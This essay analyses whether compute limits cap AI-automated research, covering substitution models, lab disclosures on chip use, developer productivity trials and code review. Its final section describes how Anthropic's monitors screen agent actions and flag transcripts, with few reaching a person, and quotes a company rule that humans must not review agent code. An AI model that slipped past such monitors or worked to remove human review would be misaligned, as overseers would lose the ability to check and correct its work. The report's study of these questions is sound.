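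Lam Research's simulator would be a good place to test the hypothesis. Researchers could give a language model and a bare optimizer the same charges and the same batch size, and run the model twice, once with the real names of the settings and once with meaningless labels. If knowledge of etching gives the language model its early advantage, the advantage should disappear when the model cannot tell which setting is pressure and which is temperature.

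## What runs short when computing replaces researchers?

Research compute will most likely run short. When research agents make cognitive labor cheap, a laboratory's progress depends more on how many experiments it can run. How much more is unclear, because nobody has a good measurement of how easily labor can make up for missing compute. Whitfill and Wu made two estimates of this from data on four AI companies. With equal weights on labor and compute, a hundredfold increase in labor would speed up research about 35-fold under one estimate and not at all under the other. Agents also run on the same kinds of chips as the experiments, so a laboratory that runs more agents may have to run fewer experiments.

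### A hundred times the labor

Economists often describe two inputs that partly replace each other with this production function:

$$Y = \left[a\,C^{\rho} + (1-a)\,L^{\rho}\right]^{1/\rho}, \qquad \sigma = \frac{1}{1-\rho}$$

Here $Y$ is the pace of research progress, $C$ is research compute and $L$ is cognitive labor, all measured relative to today, so each starts at 1. The weight $a$, between 0 and 1, sets how much compute matters compared with labor. The parameter $\rho$ measures how well one input replaces the other, and $\sigma$ is the elasticity of substitution. When $\rho$ is below zero, the inputs are complements, and a shortage of one limits what the other can do. When $\rho$ is above zero, they are substitutes. At zero, the formula becomes $C^a L^{1-a}$.

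Suppose $a$ is 0.5, compute stays at 1 and labor grows to 100. With a $\rho$ of −0.4, the labor term $100^{-0.4}$ is 0.158, so the bracket equals 0.579. Raising that to the power −2.5 gives a pace 3.9 times today's. Adding more labor pushes the labor term toward zero, but the bracket can't fall below 0.5, so the pace can't exceed $0.5^{-2.5}$, or about 5.7 times today's. The same labor gives a pace of 10 with a $\rho$ of 0, and about 30 with a $\rho$ of 0.5.

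| $\rho$ | $\sigma$ | Pace with 10 times the labor | 100 times | 10,000 times | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.4 | 0.71 | 2.4 | 3.9 | 5.3 | 5.7 |
| −0.2 | 0.83 | 2.8 | 6.0 | 15 | 32 |
| 0 | 1 | 3.2 | 10 | 100 | None |
| 0.5 | 2 | 4.3 | 30 | 2,550 | None |

In the laboratory with a $\rho$ of −0.4 that already has 100 times the labor, doubling labor again would raise the pace from 3.9 to 4.3, whereas doubling compute would raise it to 7.0.

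### Would experiments cap progress?

In a post that Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) quotes and answers, Epoch AI argued that a shortage of compute could stop AI from accelerating its own software progress without new hardware. If labor and experiments are complements, the acceleration lasts only until compute runs short. Epoch AI knew of no good estimate of the substitution parameter $\rho$ for AI research, so it looked at the rest of the economy, where complements are common. A 2014 study of American manufacturing by Oberfield and Raval put the elasticity of substitution between labor and capital at 0.7, which corresponds to a $\rho$ of about −0.4. Epoch AI thinks a value like this would end the acceleration before software became even ten times as efficient.

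Tom Davidson, who wrote Forethought's reply, isn't sure how they got that figure, but his reconstruction gives the ceiling of about 6 in the table. He reports that other economic estimates of $\rho$ range from −1.2 to −0.15, with ceilings between 2 and 100. These ceilings limit the speed of progress, not the total amount. A laboratory working at six times today's pace would still make a lot of progress, although its pace would start to fall once it neared the ceiling if ideas keep getting harder to find.

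Davidson's main objection to using numbers from factories is that the data cover too narrow a range. Studies like these typically observe the ratio of labor to capital changing by a factor of about two, while a forecast about automated research depends on the formula holding over several factors of ten. With twice the labor, the formula gives a pace of 1.38 for a $\rho$ of −0.4, 1.41 for 0 and 1.46 for 0.5. An economist would struggle to tell these apart in real data, but with 100 times the labor the paces are 3.9, 10 and 30. Davidson adds that economists use this formula mainly because it is mathematically convenient, and that nobody has tested it over such a range.

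Factory estimates also count workers without adjusting for their ability. Davidson cites a survey of eight AI researchers, who were asked how much faster AI would progress if every researcher at a company were as good as its best one instead of its median one. Their median answer was six times. These are only eight people's guesses, but if the median is right, better researchers alone would take the laboratory past the ceiling of 5.7.

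The dispute is also about which input is scarce. Davidson says it is the number of experiments, not the number of chips. If algorithms become twice as efficient, the same chips can train twice as many models of a given capability. A skeptic can answer that researchers need experiments close in size to the largest training runs, and that more efficient algorithms don't allow more of those, because the largest runs grow more capable too. Davidson replies that researchers may be able to learn from smaller and smaller runs. He also points out that the number of near-frontier experiments the world could run fell over the past decade, because the largest runs grew faster than the total supply of chips, yet algorithmic progress didn't slow down.

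The historical point is weaker than it looks, because research staff and total compute both grew quickly in those years, which could have hidden a bottleneck. The point about smaller runs depends on how well proxy runs predict large ones. Their predictions are good enough to be useful, but nobody knows whether they would still be at a much smaller fraction of the full size.

### A model with several routes

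With a negative $\rho$, the production function behaves like a chain that is only as strong as its weakest link. Davidson suggests thinking about the strongest link instead. A laboratory might improve its models by extrapolating from small runs, by designing better experiments, by writing better software around a finished model, or by having models generate training data. It needs only one of these routes to work without much extra compute. If each route $i$ has its own production function $Y_i$, the pace of progress is

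$$Y = \max(Y_1, Y_2, \dots)$$

In an invented example, today's way of working has a $\rho$ of −0.4, and a new way is only a tenth as productive today but has a $\rho$ of 0. With 100 times the labor, the old way gives a pace of 3.9 and the new way only 1, so nobody would switch. The two are equal at about 2,600 times the labor. At a million times, the new way gives 100, while the old way stays just below 5.7. An economist who observed the laboratory only before the switch would have predicted a hard ceiling.

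The economist Charles Jones has similarly suggested that long-run estimates of $\rho$ are closer to zero than short-run ones because businesses, given time, find production methods that suit their inputs. Davidson thinks fast AI researchers could reorganize their work in days or weeks. This is possible, but he offers the strongest-link idea as a way of thinking and doesn't fit it to data. A new way of doing research may itself need experiments that use a lot of computing before anyone trusts it.

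Davidson's best guess is that $\rho$ lies between −0.2 and 0. He estimates a 10 to 40 percent chance that effective training compute (training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency) will grow at least 100,000-fold in under a year without new hardware. Forethought labels the piece a rough research note.

He also says that the exact value within his range matters little until labor has grown about 100,000-fold. The formula doesn't quite support this, since with only 1,000 times the labor, the pace is 10 for a $\rho$ of −0.2 and 32 for a $\rho$ of 0.

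The weight $a$ also deserves more attention. Davidson sets it to 0.5 throughout and treats it as less important than $\rho$. But if a company divides its budget sensibly, $a$ should equal compute's current share of spending on the two inputs, which seems to be higher than 0.5. According to Epoch AI, MiniMax spent $142 million on R&D compute and $48 million on staff in the first nine months of 2025, and Z.ai spent $183 million and $72 million in the first six months. Compute made up 72 to 75 percent of the combined spending. These figures only roughly measure the share that $a$ represents, since R&D compute includes final training runs and not all staff do research.

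With a weight of 0.75, the ceiling drops from 5.7 to 2.1 at a $\rho$ of −0.4, and from 32 to 4.2 at −0.2, the pessimistic end of Davidson's range. Davidson finds any ceiling below 10 implausible because there are so many ways to use abundant labor. He would probably respond to these figures by moving $\rho$ closer to zero, while a skeptic would accept a low ceiling.

### Two answers from four companies

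Whitfill and Wu tried to measure $\sigma$ in AI research directly. They begin with an equation for how quickly algorithms improve:

$$\dot{A} = \theta A^{\phi} F(C, L)^{\lambda}$$

$A$ is the quality of the algorithms, $\dot{A}$ is its rate of improvement, and $F$ is the production function above. The constant $\theta$ sets the scale. The exponent $\phi$ says how existing progress affects further progress, and $\lambda$, which is at most 1, allows for duplicated work among researchers. Better algorithms let the same chips run more artificial researchers, so $L$ grows with $A$. Whether growth then runs away depends on $\sigma$:

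- If $\sigma$ is below 1, growth runs away only if $\phi > 1$.
- If $\sigma$ equals 1, the condition is $\phi + (1-a)\lambda > 1$.
- If $\sigma$ is above 1, the condition is $\phi + \lambda > 1$.

If $\phi$ is 0.5, $\lambda$ is 0.7 and $a$ is 0.5, the last condition holds, since the sum is 1.2, but the other two fail, with values of 0.85 and 0.5. Whitfill and Wu think a $\phi$ above 1 is implausible, because a fixed number of human researchers would then be enough to cause runaway growth.

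To estimate $\sigma$, they used data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Their regressions use 27 observations, each covering one company in one year, although the years they list add up to 25. The idea is to see how companies respond to prices:

$$\ln\frac{C}{L} = \sigma \, \ln\frac{w}{p} + \text{constant}$$

where $w$ is the wage and $p$ is the price of a unit of computing. If computing becomes 10 percent cheaper relative to wages and companies respond by using about 31 percent more of it per employee, $\sigma$ is about 2.6. That is close to what they found. The estimate was 2.58, which makes labor and compute strong substitutes.

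They then repeated the analysis with the number of near-frontier experiments in place of raw compute. They calculated this number by dividing a company's research compute by the compute it used to train its models, so an experiment gets bigger as the models do. The estimated elasticity was −0.10. A negative elasticity is impossible in the economic model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and an elasticity of zero would mean that extra labor achieves nothing without extra experiments.

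The same history can support both answers. Suppose that wages stay the same, computing becomes 10 times cheaper, and a company's largest training runs and its research compute per employee both grow 1,000-fold. The use of raw compute per employee rose 1,000-fold in response to a tenfold fall in price, so $\sigma$ is 3 by that measure. But an experiment the size of the largest run now costs 100 times as much, and the company still runs the same number of them per employee. It didn't replace any of these experiments with labor when they became more expensive, so $\sigma$ is 0 by this measure.

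The real data are too thin to choose between the two versions. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always one third of training compute, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. This makes the number of near-frontier experiments constant, and they warn that the second estimate could therefore be badly wrong. Training compute appears on both sides of the second regression and cancels out, so the estimate of −0.10 depends only on how headcount changed. The same assumption undermines their main argument against the raw-compute version, which is that adding training compute to the regression should not have changed the result if that version were correct. With research compute set as a fixed share of training compute, the result would probably have changed anyway.

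The ratio is also in doubt. Denain and Wu estimate that final training runs took about a tenth of OpenAI's R&D compute spending in 2024, which would make the ratio of other R&D to final training about nine to one rather than one to three. The two figures may define training differently. Using the wrong ratio would not matter if the true ratio had stayed constant, but nobody knows whether it did.

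Epoch AI's example from manufacturing is within the margin of error for the experiments version. A rough 95 percent range extends up to 0.72, using the larger of the two standard errors that Whitfill and Wu report for that version. Both versions also have other weaknesses. The headcounts include staff who do no research, many of the wages come from job postings and salary websites, and companies may have bought compute for reasons that also affected wages.

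Cunningham and colleagues, who include both Whitfill and Wu, call the 2025 findings inconclusive and propose a better test, which would give research teams randomly chosen amounts of labor and compute and compare their progress. Because this would be expensive, they suggest using AI agents in place of human researchers, or asking managers how much more their teams would achieve with twice the staff, twice the compute or both.

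### Is the feedback strong enough to sustain itself?

In their 2026 paper, Cunningham and colleagues avoid having to know the whole production function. They ask how much one improvement in AI contributes to the next, and look for the point at which progress would keep accelerating without more people or chips. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmark results into one score. For progress to sustain its own acceleration, the product of three quantities has to exceed 1:

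1. **The return to research.** This is the percentage gain in algorithmic efficiency from 1 percent more research effort. Efficiency and effort have both roughly tripled each year, so the paper sets the return at 1.
2. **The effect of capability on research.** This is how much research effort rises when AI gains one ECI point.
3. **The effect of efficiency on capability.** A 1 percent gain in algorithmic efficiency is worth about 0.065 ECI points, judging by how scores have risen with training compute.

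Suppose algorithms become 1 percent more efficient, which raises capability by 0.065 points. If each point of capability adds 15 percent to research effort, effort rises by about 1 percent and algorithms improve by another 1 percent, so the process sustains itself. If each point adds less than 15 percent, each round of improvement is smaller than the one before.

The paper roughly estimates that the actual effect is a 9 percent gain in productivity per point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was released in February 2025, when it was unclear whether AI sped up engineering at all. Anthropic's engineers have since reported a fourfold gain in productivity from using Claude, which works out to about 9 percent per point, compounded over the 16 points. At this rate, an initial improvement of 1 percent leads to a second of 0.59 percent and a third of 0.34 percent.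 The rounds add up to about 2.4 percent, so the feedback more than doubles the original improvement before dying out.

Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold gain is very likely an overestimate, which would put the true effect further below the threshold. But they also think the effect has been growing, so an average over 16 points could understate the effect at the latest ones.

The threshold is just as uncertain. It is based on algorithmic efficiency tripling each year, but the paper also cites an estimate of a tenfold annual gain for the whole process of developing a model. At that rate, the threshold would fall to about 7 percent, below the estimated 9 percent. At the slowest rate the paper cites, a factor of 1.5 a year for small models, it would rise to about 40 percent. In a note for METR, Whitfill and Cunningham call the calibration "very loose" and a first draft. They say the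 link from capability to faster algorithmic progress is the most uncertain, and that they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

The paper offers another way to estimate this link that ties it to the supply of chips. Under some simplifying assumptions, the effect of one ECI point on research equals the share of R&D spending that goes to running AI researchers, multiplied by a factor that measures how much a more capable agent is worth compared with more agents. Older studies imply that this factor is between 0.15 and 0.3. At 0.3, a laboratory would need to spend about half of its R&D budget on running agents to reach the 15 percent threshold. At 0.15, even the whole budget would fall just short. Companies don't publish the share they spend on running agents, and the range for the factor combines two studies of different tasks and models.

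Even a real acceleration could be brief if agents speed up only part of the work. Suppose training a model requires two processes that each use half of the compute, and agents improve only one of them. Making that process 10 times as efficient cuts the total compute by 45 percent, and no further improvement to it could bring the cut above 50 percent. Cunningham and colleagues call these brief accelerations growth spurts, and expect agents to help most where checking whether a change worked takes few resources.

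### One supply of chips

Chipmakers, by contrast, could run far more simulations and still process as many wafers as before. A TCAD program runs on ordinary computers, which became much cheaper over the decades, and an extra simulation uses none of the factory's capacity. Simulations and wafers share a budget, but at Lam Research's prices one real recipe costs as much as about 9,000 simulated ones.

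A laboratory that needs chips for its agents often has to take them from its experiments. The production-function examples above leave this out, because they hold research compute at 1 while labor grows. Suppose instead that a laboratory has one unit of chips and one unit of human labor, and that its chips would supply 100 units of labor if they all ran agents. The best division then depends on $\rho$, again with an $a$ of 0.5:

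| $\rho$ | Best share of chips for agents | Pace of progress | Pace if 100 times the labor took no chips from experiments |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.4 | 20% | 2.5 | 3.9 |
| 0 | 50% | 5.1 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 99% | 25 | 30 |

Sharing the chips cuts the pace by about a third when $\rho$ is −0.4 and by half when it is 0. The reduction is much smaller at 0.5, where agents can largely substitute for experiments.

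The best share of chips to give agents also changes as agents improve. At a $\rho$ of −0.4, the laboratory shouldn't use agents until a unit of chips supplies more than one unit of labor. The best share is 28 percent when it supplies 10 units, then falls to 20 percent at 100 and 12 percent at 1,000, because a few chips then provide all the labor that the experiments can use. At a $\rho$ of 0.5, the share keeps rising toward 100 percent. If laboratories publish how they divide their chips over the next few years, that data could therefore provide some evidence about $\rho$.

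Davidson argues that labor can replace compute in principle, using the extreme case of a vast number of AI researchers who do a neural network's arithmetic in their heads instead of running the experiment. He accepts that this isn't feasible. If the AI researchers ran on the same chips as the experiments, the substitution would use more computing than it saved, because an agent needs far more computing to reason through a calculation than a chip needs to do it.

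### What laboratories disclose

Companies publish little about this division. The most detailed recent figures come from Anthropic's filing for its stock-market listing, which IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* (2026) dates to October 26, 2026. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) breaks down the spending, partly with its own estimates:

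| Anthropic's compute and infrastructure | First half of 2025 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Total | $2.33 billion | $8.95 billion |
| Serving customers | $1.02 billion | $2.38 billion |
| Free access to Claude, at most (estimate) | $0.12 billion | $0.64 billion |
| Training, research and internal use, at least (estimate) | $1.20 billion | $5.93 billion |

The share for training, research and internal use rose from about 51 to 66 percent. This category combines experiments, final training runs and Anthropic's own use of Claude, so we can't tell from it whether agents are displacing experiments. In the filing, Anthropic describes its computing as "a single, shared resource across all workloads", which supports the idea of a common supply. It also says that customers want more computing than it can provide.

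Customers therefore also compete for the chips. Anthropic took in $16.29 billion in revenue during those six months, or almost $7 for each dollar it spent on computing to serve customers. If it could have sold more at similar prices, each dollar of computing it kept for research cost it several dollars in lost sales. The next customer would probably have paid less than that average, but an experiment may still cost a company much more than its computing bill.

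Companies can also loosen the limit over time by using revenue to buy more chips. Anthropic's spending on training, research and internal use grew about fivefold in a year. Cunningham and colleagues include this loop in a larger version of their model, where better AI raises income and income pays for more compute. The ceilings in the production function apply only while the amount of compute is fixed, and so far it has grown quickly. But new chips take time to arrive, and Anthropic says it buys capacity 12 to 18 months ahead.

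OpenAI announced in July that its internal coding agents' share of research compute had grown 100-fold in six months, but it did not disclose the share itself (*GPT‑5.6*, 2026). Since no share can exceed 100 percent, the agents must have started with 1 percent or less. Their share could have grown from 0.01 to 1 percent, which would hardly affect experiments, or from 0.3 to 30 percent, which would take almost a third of the chips. Neither case would settle the value of $\rho$, because in the example above the agents' share rises at first even when labor and compute are strong complements.

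OpenAI's internal use of agents, measured in tokens (the pieces of text a model reads and writes), grew about 22-fold over the same period. That total also covers departments such as sales and finance, so it can't be compared directly with the research figure. OpenAI cautions that these numbers don't measure research progress.

### Agents that free up chips

Agents can also offset some of the computing they use. Denain and Wu note that experiments tend to use chips less efficiently than final training runs do, because chips sit idle between runs and jobs fail or need debugging. An agent that monitors experiments around the clock could reduce this waste. If useful work rose from 20 to 30 percent of the chips' capacity, the laboratory could run 50 percent more experiments on the same hardware. It could repeat such a gain only a limited number of times, since useful work cannot exceed 100 percent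 of capacity.

Faster software has the same effect. OpenAI says that GPT-5.6 Sol autonomously achieved several efficiency gains in the company's systems while demand for its models was growing faster than its capacity. The gains were in running finished models, but they can free chips for research if the company doesn't use those chips to serve more customers.

A laboratory that gives 10 percent of its research chips to agents must run 11 percent more experiments on each remaining chip to keep the total number of experiments the same. In METR's speedrun test, the best agent made a heavily optimized training program only about 1.5 percent faster. A laboratory's own code has probably been optimized less than that program, which would leave its agents more improvements to find.

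## What has happened to researchers' work at AI laboratories?

At Anthropic, AI now writes most of the code, and engineers spend more of their effort directing it and checking its output. OpenAI describes a similar change. Neither company has shown that it needs fewer researchers as a result. The estimated gains in useful work are also much smaller than the growth in the amount of code.

### What the laboratories measure

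Most of the available figures come from the companies themselves. Anthropic measures the share of merged code (code added to the company's shared codebase) that Claude wrote. In September 2026 it also published an index of how much of its AI R&D Claude performs. The index runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (full autonomy), as Raj explains in *AI is now building AI*. Also in September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", which it defines as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

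| Company and date | Figure | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, May 2026 | Over 80% | Lines of merged code that the company can attribute to Claude |
| Anthropic, August 2026 | 26% | AI R&D that Claude "leads" (AL4), doing most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises |
| Anthropic, August 2026 | Over 90% | AI R&D at AL3 or above; at AL3, Claude does large parts of a task under close direction |
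| OpenAI, mid-August 2026 | 3.1 | Eight-hour days of agent running time for each day of human work |
| OpenAI, six months to July 2026 | Over half | Successful tasks, of a kind that takes people 4 to 8 hours, in which a person stepped in at least once |

Before February 2025, Claude wrote a low single-digit percentage of Anthropic's merged code. Anthropic considers its 80 percent figure conservative, because its records miss some of Claude's work and the other 20 percent includes code that other software generated. Its leaders have put the share at 90 percent or more, but their figures include scripts and experimental code. In January 2026, a spokesperson gave a company-wide range of 70 to 90 percent (Fortune, 2026). These figures may not all measure the same thing, so they don't show how fast the share rose during 2026.

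A high share of AI-written code also doesn't mean that people write much less than before. The typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. If an engineer used to merge 100 lines a day and now merges 800, and Claude writes 80 percent of them, the remaining 160 lines are still more than the original 100. Some of those 160 will be machine-generated too, but by this calculation most of the AI's code added to what people were already producing.

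The index covers research as well as programming. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) describes how Anthropic built it. The company sampled about 15,000 tasks from its July 2026 work records, Slack messages and other internal documents, and sorted them into categories, with 378 at the finest level. Claude then researched how staff do each kind of task, and a separate Claude model rated the level of automation. By this method, the share of work that Claude leads rose from under 1 percent in February to 26 percent in August, and Claude was not fully autonomous in any area.

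Anthropic therefore used its own product to rate how much work that product does. Outside evaluators may be able to check the ratings. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that the company plans to give several organizations access to internal systems and data comparable to that of its staff.

Even with perfect ratings, the index would be a poor measure of how much labor the company saves. Suppose a set of projects used to take 100 hours, and Claude now leads the work that took 26 of them and collaborates on the work that took 64, while the other 10 are unchanged. The index is 26 percent however much time Claude saves. If supervising takes a tenth of the old time and collaboration halves it, the projects now take 44.6 hours, so the staff work 2.2 times as fast. If supervising takes half of the old time and collaboration saves only a fifth,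 the projects take 74.2 hours, and the staff work 1.35 times as fast.

OpenAI's figure of 3.1 agent-workdays has a similar limit. It equals about 25 hours of running time for every eight-hour human day, or roughly one agent working around the clock for each researcher. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* interprets it as a measure of how much work OpenAI hands to agents, not how many researchers they could replace. The median researcher used more than $600 of AI a day at the prices OpenAI charges customers. At the $150 an hour that METR used for its speedrun comparison, that would buy four hours of human work.

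OpenAI also sorted its agents' output by type of work. Every type grew between January and August, notably monitoring runs and giving technical help, but high-level planning remained a tiny fraction of the output. People still decide what to work on, which results to pursue and whether to scale up a system.

### More activity than progress

Anthropic says the eightfold rise in code almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. The fourfold gain its staff reported is the median answer from a March 2026 poll of 130 people, and the company expects the true gain to be somewhat lower.

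Some of the extra output is work that nobody would have done by hand. In April 2026, Claude made over 800 fixes that reduced one class of software errors by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that the job would have taken a person four years. Anthropic would hardly have assigned someone to the job for that long, so an estimate of productivity should count the value of the fixes rather than four years of saved labor.

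METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April to try to separate AI's effect on the speed of their work from its effect on the work's value. The survey asked how much longer their tasks would have taken without AI and, in several ways, how much more valuable their work had become. The median answer was a factor of 3 for speed and between 1.4 and 2 for value. One likely reason for the difference is that people take on jobs that AI makes quick but that matter less to the project, such as building a polished dashboard for their data.

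Even the lower figures may be too high. METR examined seven people who had reported at least a tenfold gain in value on two or more questions. It could see public results of the work for two of them, and was confident that both had overstated their gains. METR's own staff, who know its earlier findings on this kind of error, gave the lowest estimates of any group. Only about 2 percent of the people METR emailed responded, so enthusiasts may also be overrepresented.

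Anthropic reported in September 2026 that it had found no sustained doubling of progress attributable to AI. This is consistent with a fourfold gain on some tasks. If agents make 60 percent of the work on a new model four times as fast and leave the rest unchanged, the whole job goes only 1.8 times as fast. Computer scientists call this limit Amdahl's law, and Anthropic says it has already encountered it because human code review has become a new bottleneck.

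OpenAI's figures leave the same uncertainty. Its researchers ran more experiments per person in August 2026 than in any month since the company began counting in January 2025, but the company's compute also grew a lot in that time. Researchers with more chips would have run more experiments even without help from agents.

METR has also criticized the use of staff opinion in safety decisions. Its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which examines Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, argues that Anthropic overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before fully automating it. A survey asking whether a model can replace a researcher could miss such a speedup.

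### What happened when developers worked with and without AI

The best way to measure the effect of AI on a task is to randomize whether people may use it. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) did this for METR in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*. They recruited 16 open-source developers to work on 246 tasks in mature projects, and randomly allowed or prohibited AI for each task. The developers had an average of five years' experience on these projects.

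Tasks took the developers 19 percent longer when they were free to use AI. They had expected AI to cut their time by 24 percent, and afterward they believed that it had cut their time by 20 percent.

The trial was small, and it is less certain that the developers slowed down than that they misjudged their speed. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) reanalyzed the data with a different method for small samples and got a 95 percent interval from 0.2 percent faster to 41.6 percent slower, which just includes no effect. METR's interval runs from about 2 to 39 percent slower. Neither interval includes the 20 percent saving the developers believed they had made.

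*Counting the Bandages* also found that the same data could be reported as "24 percent more hours". The 19 percent figure is an average of proportional changes, while the 24 percent figure compares total time and so gives long tasks more weight. For example, if AI had no effect on a one-hour task but stretched a ten-hour task to 13 hours, the typical proportional slowdown would be 14 percent, but total time would rise by 27 percent. A manager planning staffing needs to know the change in total time.

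METR (2026) began a larger experiment in August 2025, with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. The returning developers finished tasks 18 percent faster with AI and the new ones 4 percent faster, but both confidence intervals included zero. METR considers the results unreliable because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some declined to take part, and 30 to 50 percent of participants said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without it. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made both problems worse.

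This kind of selection can hide a large effect. Suppose AI saves no time on seven of a developer's ten tasks and cuts the other three from 20 hours to two. If the developer submits only the seven, the experiment will show no speedup. Participants who ran several agents at once also found it hard to say how long a task had taken, because they worked on something else while they waited. METR thinks developers probably gained more from AI in early 2026 than a year before, but regards its data as very weak evidence of how much more.

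People's memories of the earlier period deserve the same caution. Respondents to METR's survey recalled that AI had already made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025, during the trial that found a slowdown. The two groups were different people doing different work, so both results could be right, but the trial's participants had overestimated how much AI helped them.

### The company that doubled its pull requests

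Studies of ordinary companies offer larger samples, but without random assignment. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a medium-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer asked them to use AI to double the number of pull requests they merged within a year. A pull request is a proposed change that colleagues can inspect before it becomes part of the shared code.

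The company reached that point in the tenth month. Active developers made an average of 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, 2.09 times as many. He and colleagues attribute only part of this increase to AI. Their main estimate is that AI raised output by a factor of 1.46, based on comparing how each developer's output changed after starting to use AI with how colleagues' output changed over the same months. Two stricter methods gave average gains of 14 and 18 percent, though the 18 percent gain was not statistically significant. He and colleagues think these methods understate the benefit, which grows as people gain experience with the tools.

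The median pull request grew from 35 to 61 lines, which suggests that developers did not reach the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces. Longer hours explain at most a fifth of the gain. The benefit was concentrated in newer code, where adopting AI raised output by 44 percent. In code from before 2022, the increase was 12 percent, too small to distinguish from zero. This may help explain the slowdown METR found, since the developers it studied also worked on mature projects.

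The extra code still had to go through review. The total number of pull requests rose 3.1-fold and the number of reviewers only 1.5-fold, so each reviewer had twice as many to handle. The company gave much of the work to AI:

| Share of pull requests | Before | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| At least one review by a person | 89% | 68% |
| At least one review by AI | About 19% | About 84% |
| A review with comments written by a person | About 39% | About 21% |

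Despite these percentages, people reviewed more code than before, though they reviewed a smaller share of it carefully. Because there were 3.1 times as many pull requests, about 2.4 times as many received some human review, and about 1.7 times as many received written comments. Most of the additional reviews were approvals without comment.

He and colleagues found no sign of a sudden drop in quality. The share of changes that developers later reversed did not rise, and developers were no more likely to submit a bug fix shortly after merging AI-written code than to submit a new feature. These measures would miss outages, undiscovered bugs and code that becomes hard to maintain. The company doesn't develop frontier models, and it gave its staff AI tools without spending limits, which makes it a favorable case.

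### Do the laboratories need fewer people?

Neither Anthropic's nor OpenAI's September report answers this. Anthropic measures Claude's share of the work, how agents are supervised, and how computing is divided between safety and other research. OpenAI compares agents' hours with human hours but gives no headcount, and it uses "researcher" for anyone in its research organization, including people who build infrastructure or manage projects. There don't seem to be public yearly staff counts for OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind from 2023 to 2026 that separate researchers and engineers from sales, support and administrative staff.

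Total employment would be a poor measure of how agents have changed researchers' work, because its growth would mostly reflect the expansion of the business. A company growing as fast as Anthropic needs more people to sell its products, support customers and run its systems.

Even a count of researchers would need careful interpretation. If a laboratory had twice as many researchers and five times as much research compute, each researcher would be responsible for 2.5 times as much compute as before. Agents could explain the increase, but so could larger experiments, since a training run on 5,000 chips doesn't need five times as many people as one on 1,000. The useful measure is human hours per project, including time spent supervising and correcting agents. METR has suggested combining time-use studies with carefully worded surveys, which could measure this better than the counts of code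 and running time that companies publish now.

There is some direct evidence that coding agents have taken over part of engineers' work and that the engineers have moved to other tasks, as many chip engineers did when simulation spread. Several teams at OpenAI held office hours to help researchers fix problems with their experiments. Attendance fell in 2026 as researchers took these problems to coding agents, and one team stopped holding sessions and used the time to improve its systems. Posts in one of the main internal technical support channels also declined. Agents may also have reduced hiring, if OpenAI would otherwise have hired more support engineers.

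Not everyone at the laboratories likes the change. One Anthropic employee, who used to trade small favors with colleagues, called each request that now goes to Claude "a lost bid for human collaboration".

### Reviewing agents and running simulators

Reviewing AI agents' work resembles the simulation jobs that became more common in chipmaking, because in both, computers produce far more results than before and someone has to find the bad ones. Both also require much of the old expertise, since an engineer who has never processed a wafer will struggle to spot an implausible simulation, and a researcher who has never debugged a training run may approve a faulty one.

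However, simulation became a specialty with its own staff and training, whereas reviewing is mostly added to people's existing jobs. At the company that He and colleagues studied, developers handled more pull requests alongside their own work, and the company didn't create a department of reviewers. In *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), developers reported that AI had increased the number and size of changes they had to review, and that some colleagues submitted AI-written code without taking proper responsibility for it. This can tire reviewers, who then read superficially or skip the review.

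More review work doesn't necessarily mean more jobs. Suppose a researcher used to spend 30 hours a week writing code and 5 reviewing it. With agents, the researcher spends 5 hours giving instructions and 15 reviewing. Review time has tripled, but total time has fallen from 35 hours to 20. The laboratory could cut staff or start more projects with the same people. Chipmakers mostly used their savings to attempt harder processes, and a laboratory with plenty of ideas could do something similar as long as it has the compute to test them.

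### Agents can learn to review

The chipmakers' record may be a poor guide to how long researchers' new work will last. Better process simulators never put their users' jobs at risk, because even a perfect simulator can't decide which recipes are worth trying. But an agent that can write code can also read it, and getting better at one tends to improve the other.

Laboratories already use agents for part of their code review. At Anthropic, an automated Claude reviewer checks proposed changes for bugs and security flaws before they can be merged. The company ran the reviewer on past changes and found that it would have caught about a third of the bugs that had got past skilled engineers and caused incidents on its claude.ai service.

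Supervision of the agents is even more automated. According to Raj, around 30,000 agents were working at any time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform in August 2026. One monitoring system checks every action before an agent carries it out, and blocked about one in 47,000. Another examines finished work and marks about 100,000 transcripts a week for further review. Only about 50 of those reach a person, so human supervisors at this stage mostly see what the software selects.

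Some companies want to remove people from code review entirely. *Level Up!* quotes the software company StrongDM's instructions to its agents, which include the rule that humans must not review code. Other developers it quotes insist on making the final decision to merge themselves, or on having humans review particular concerns.

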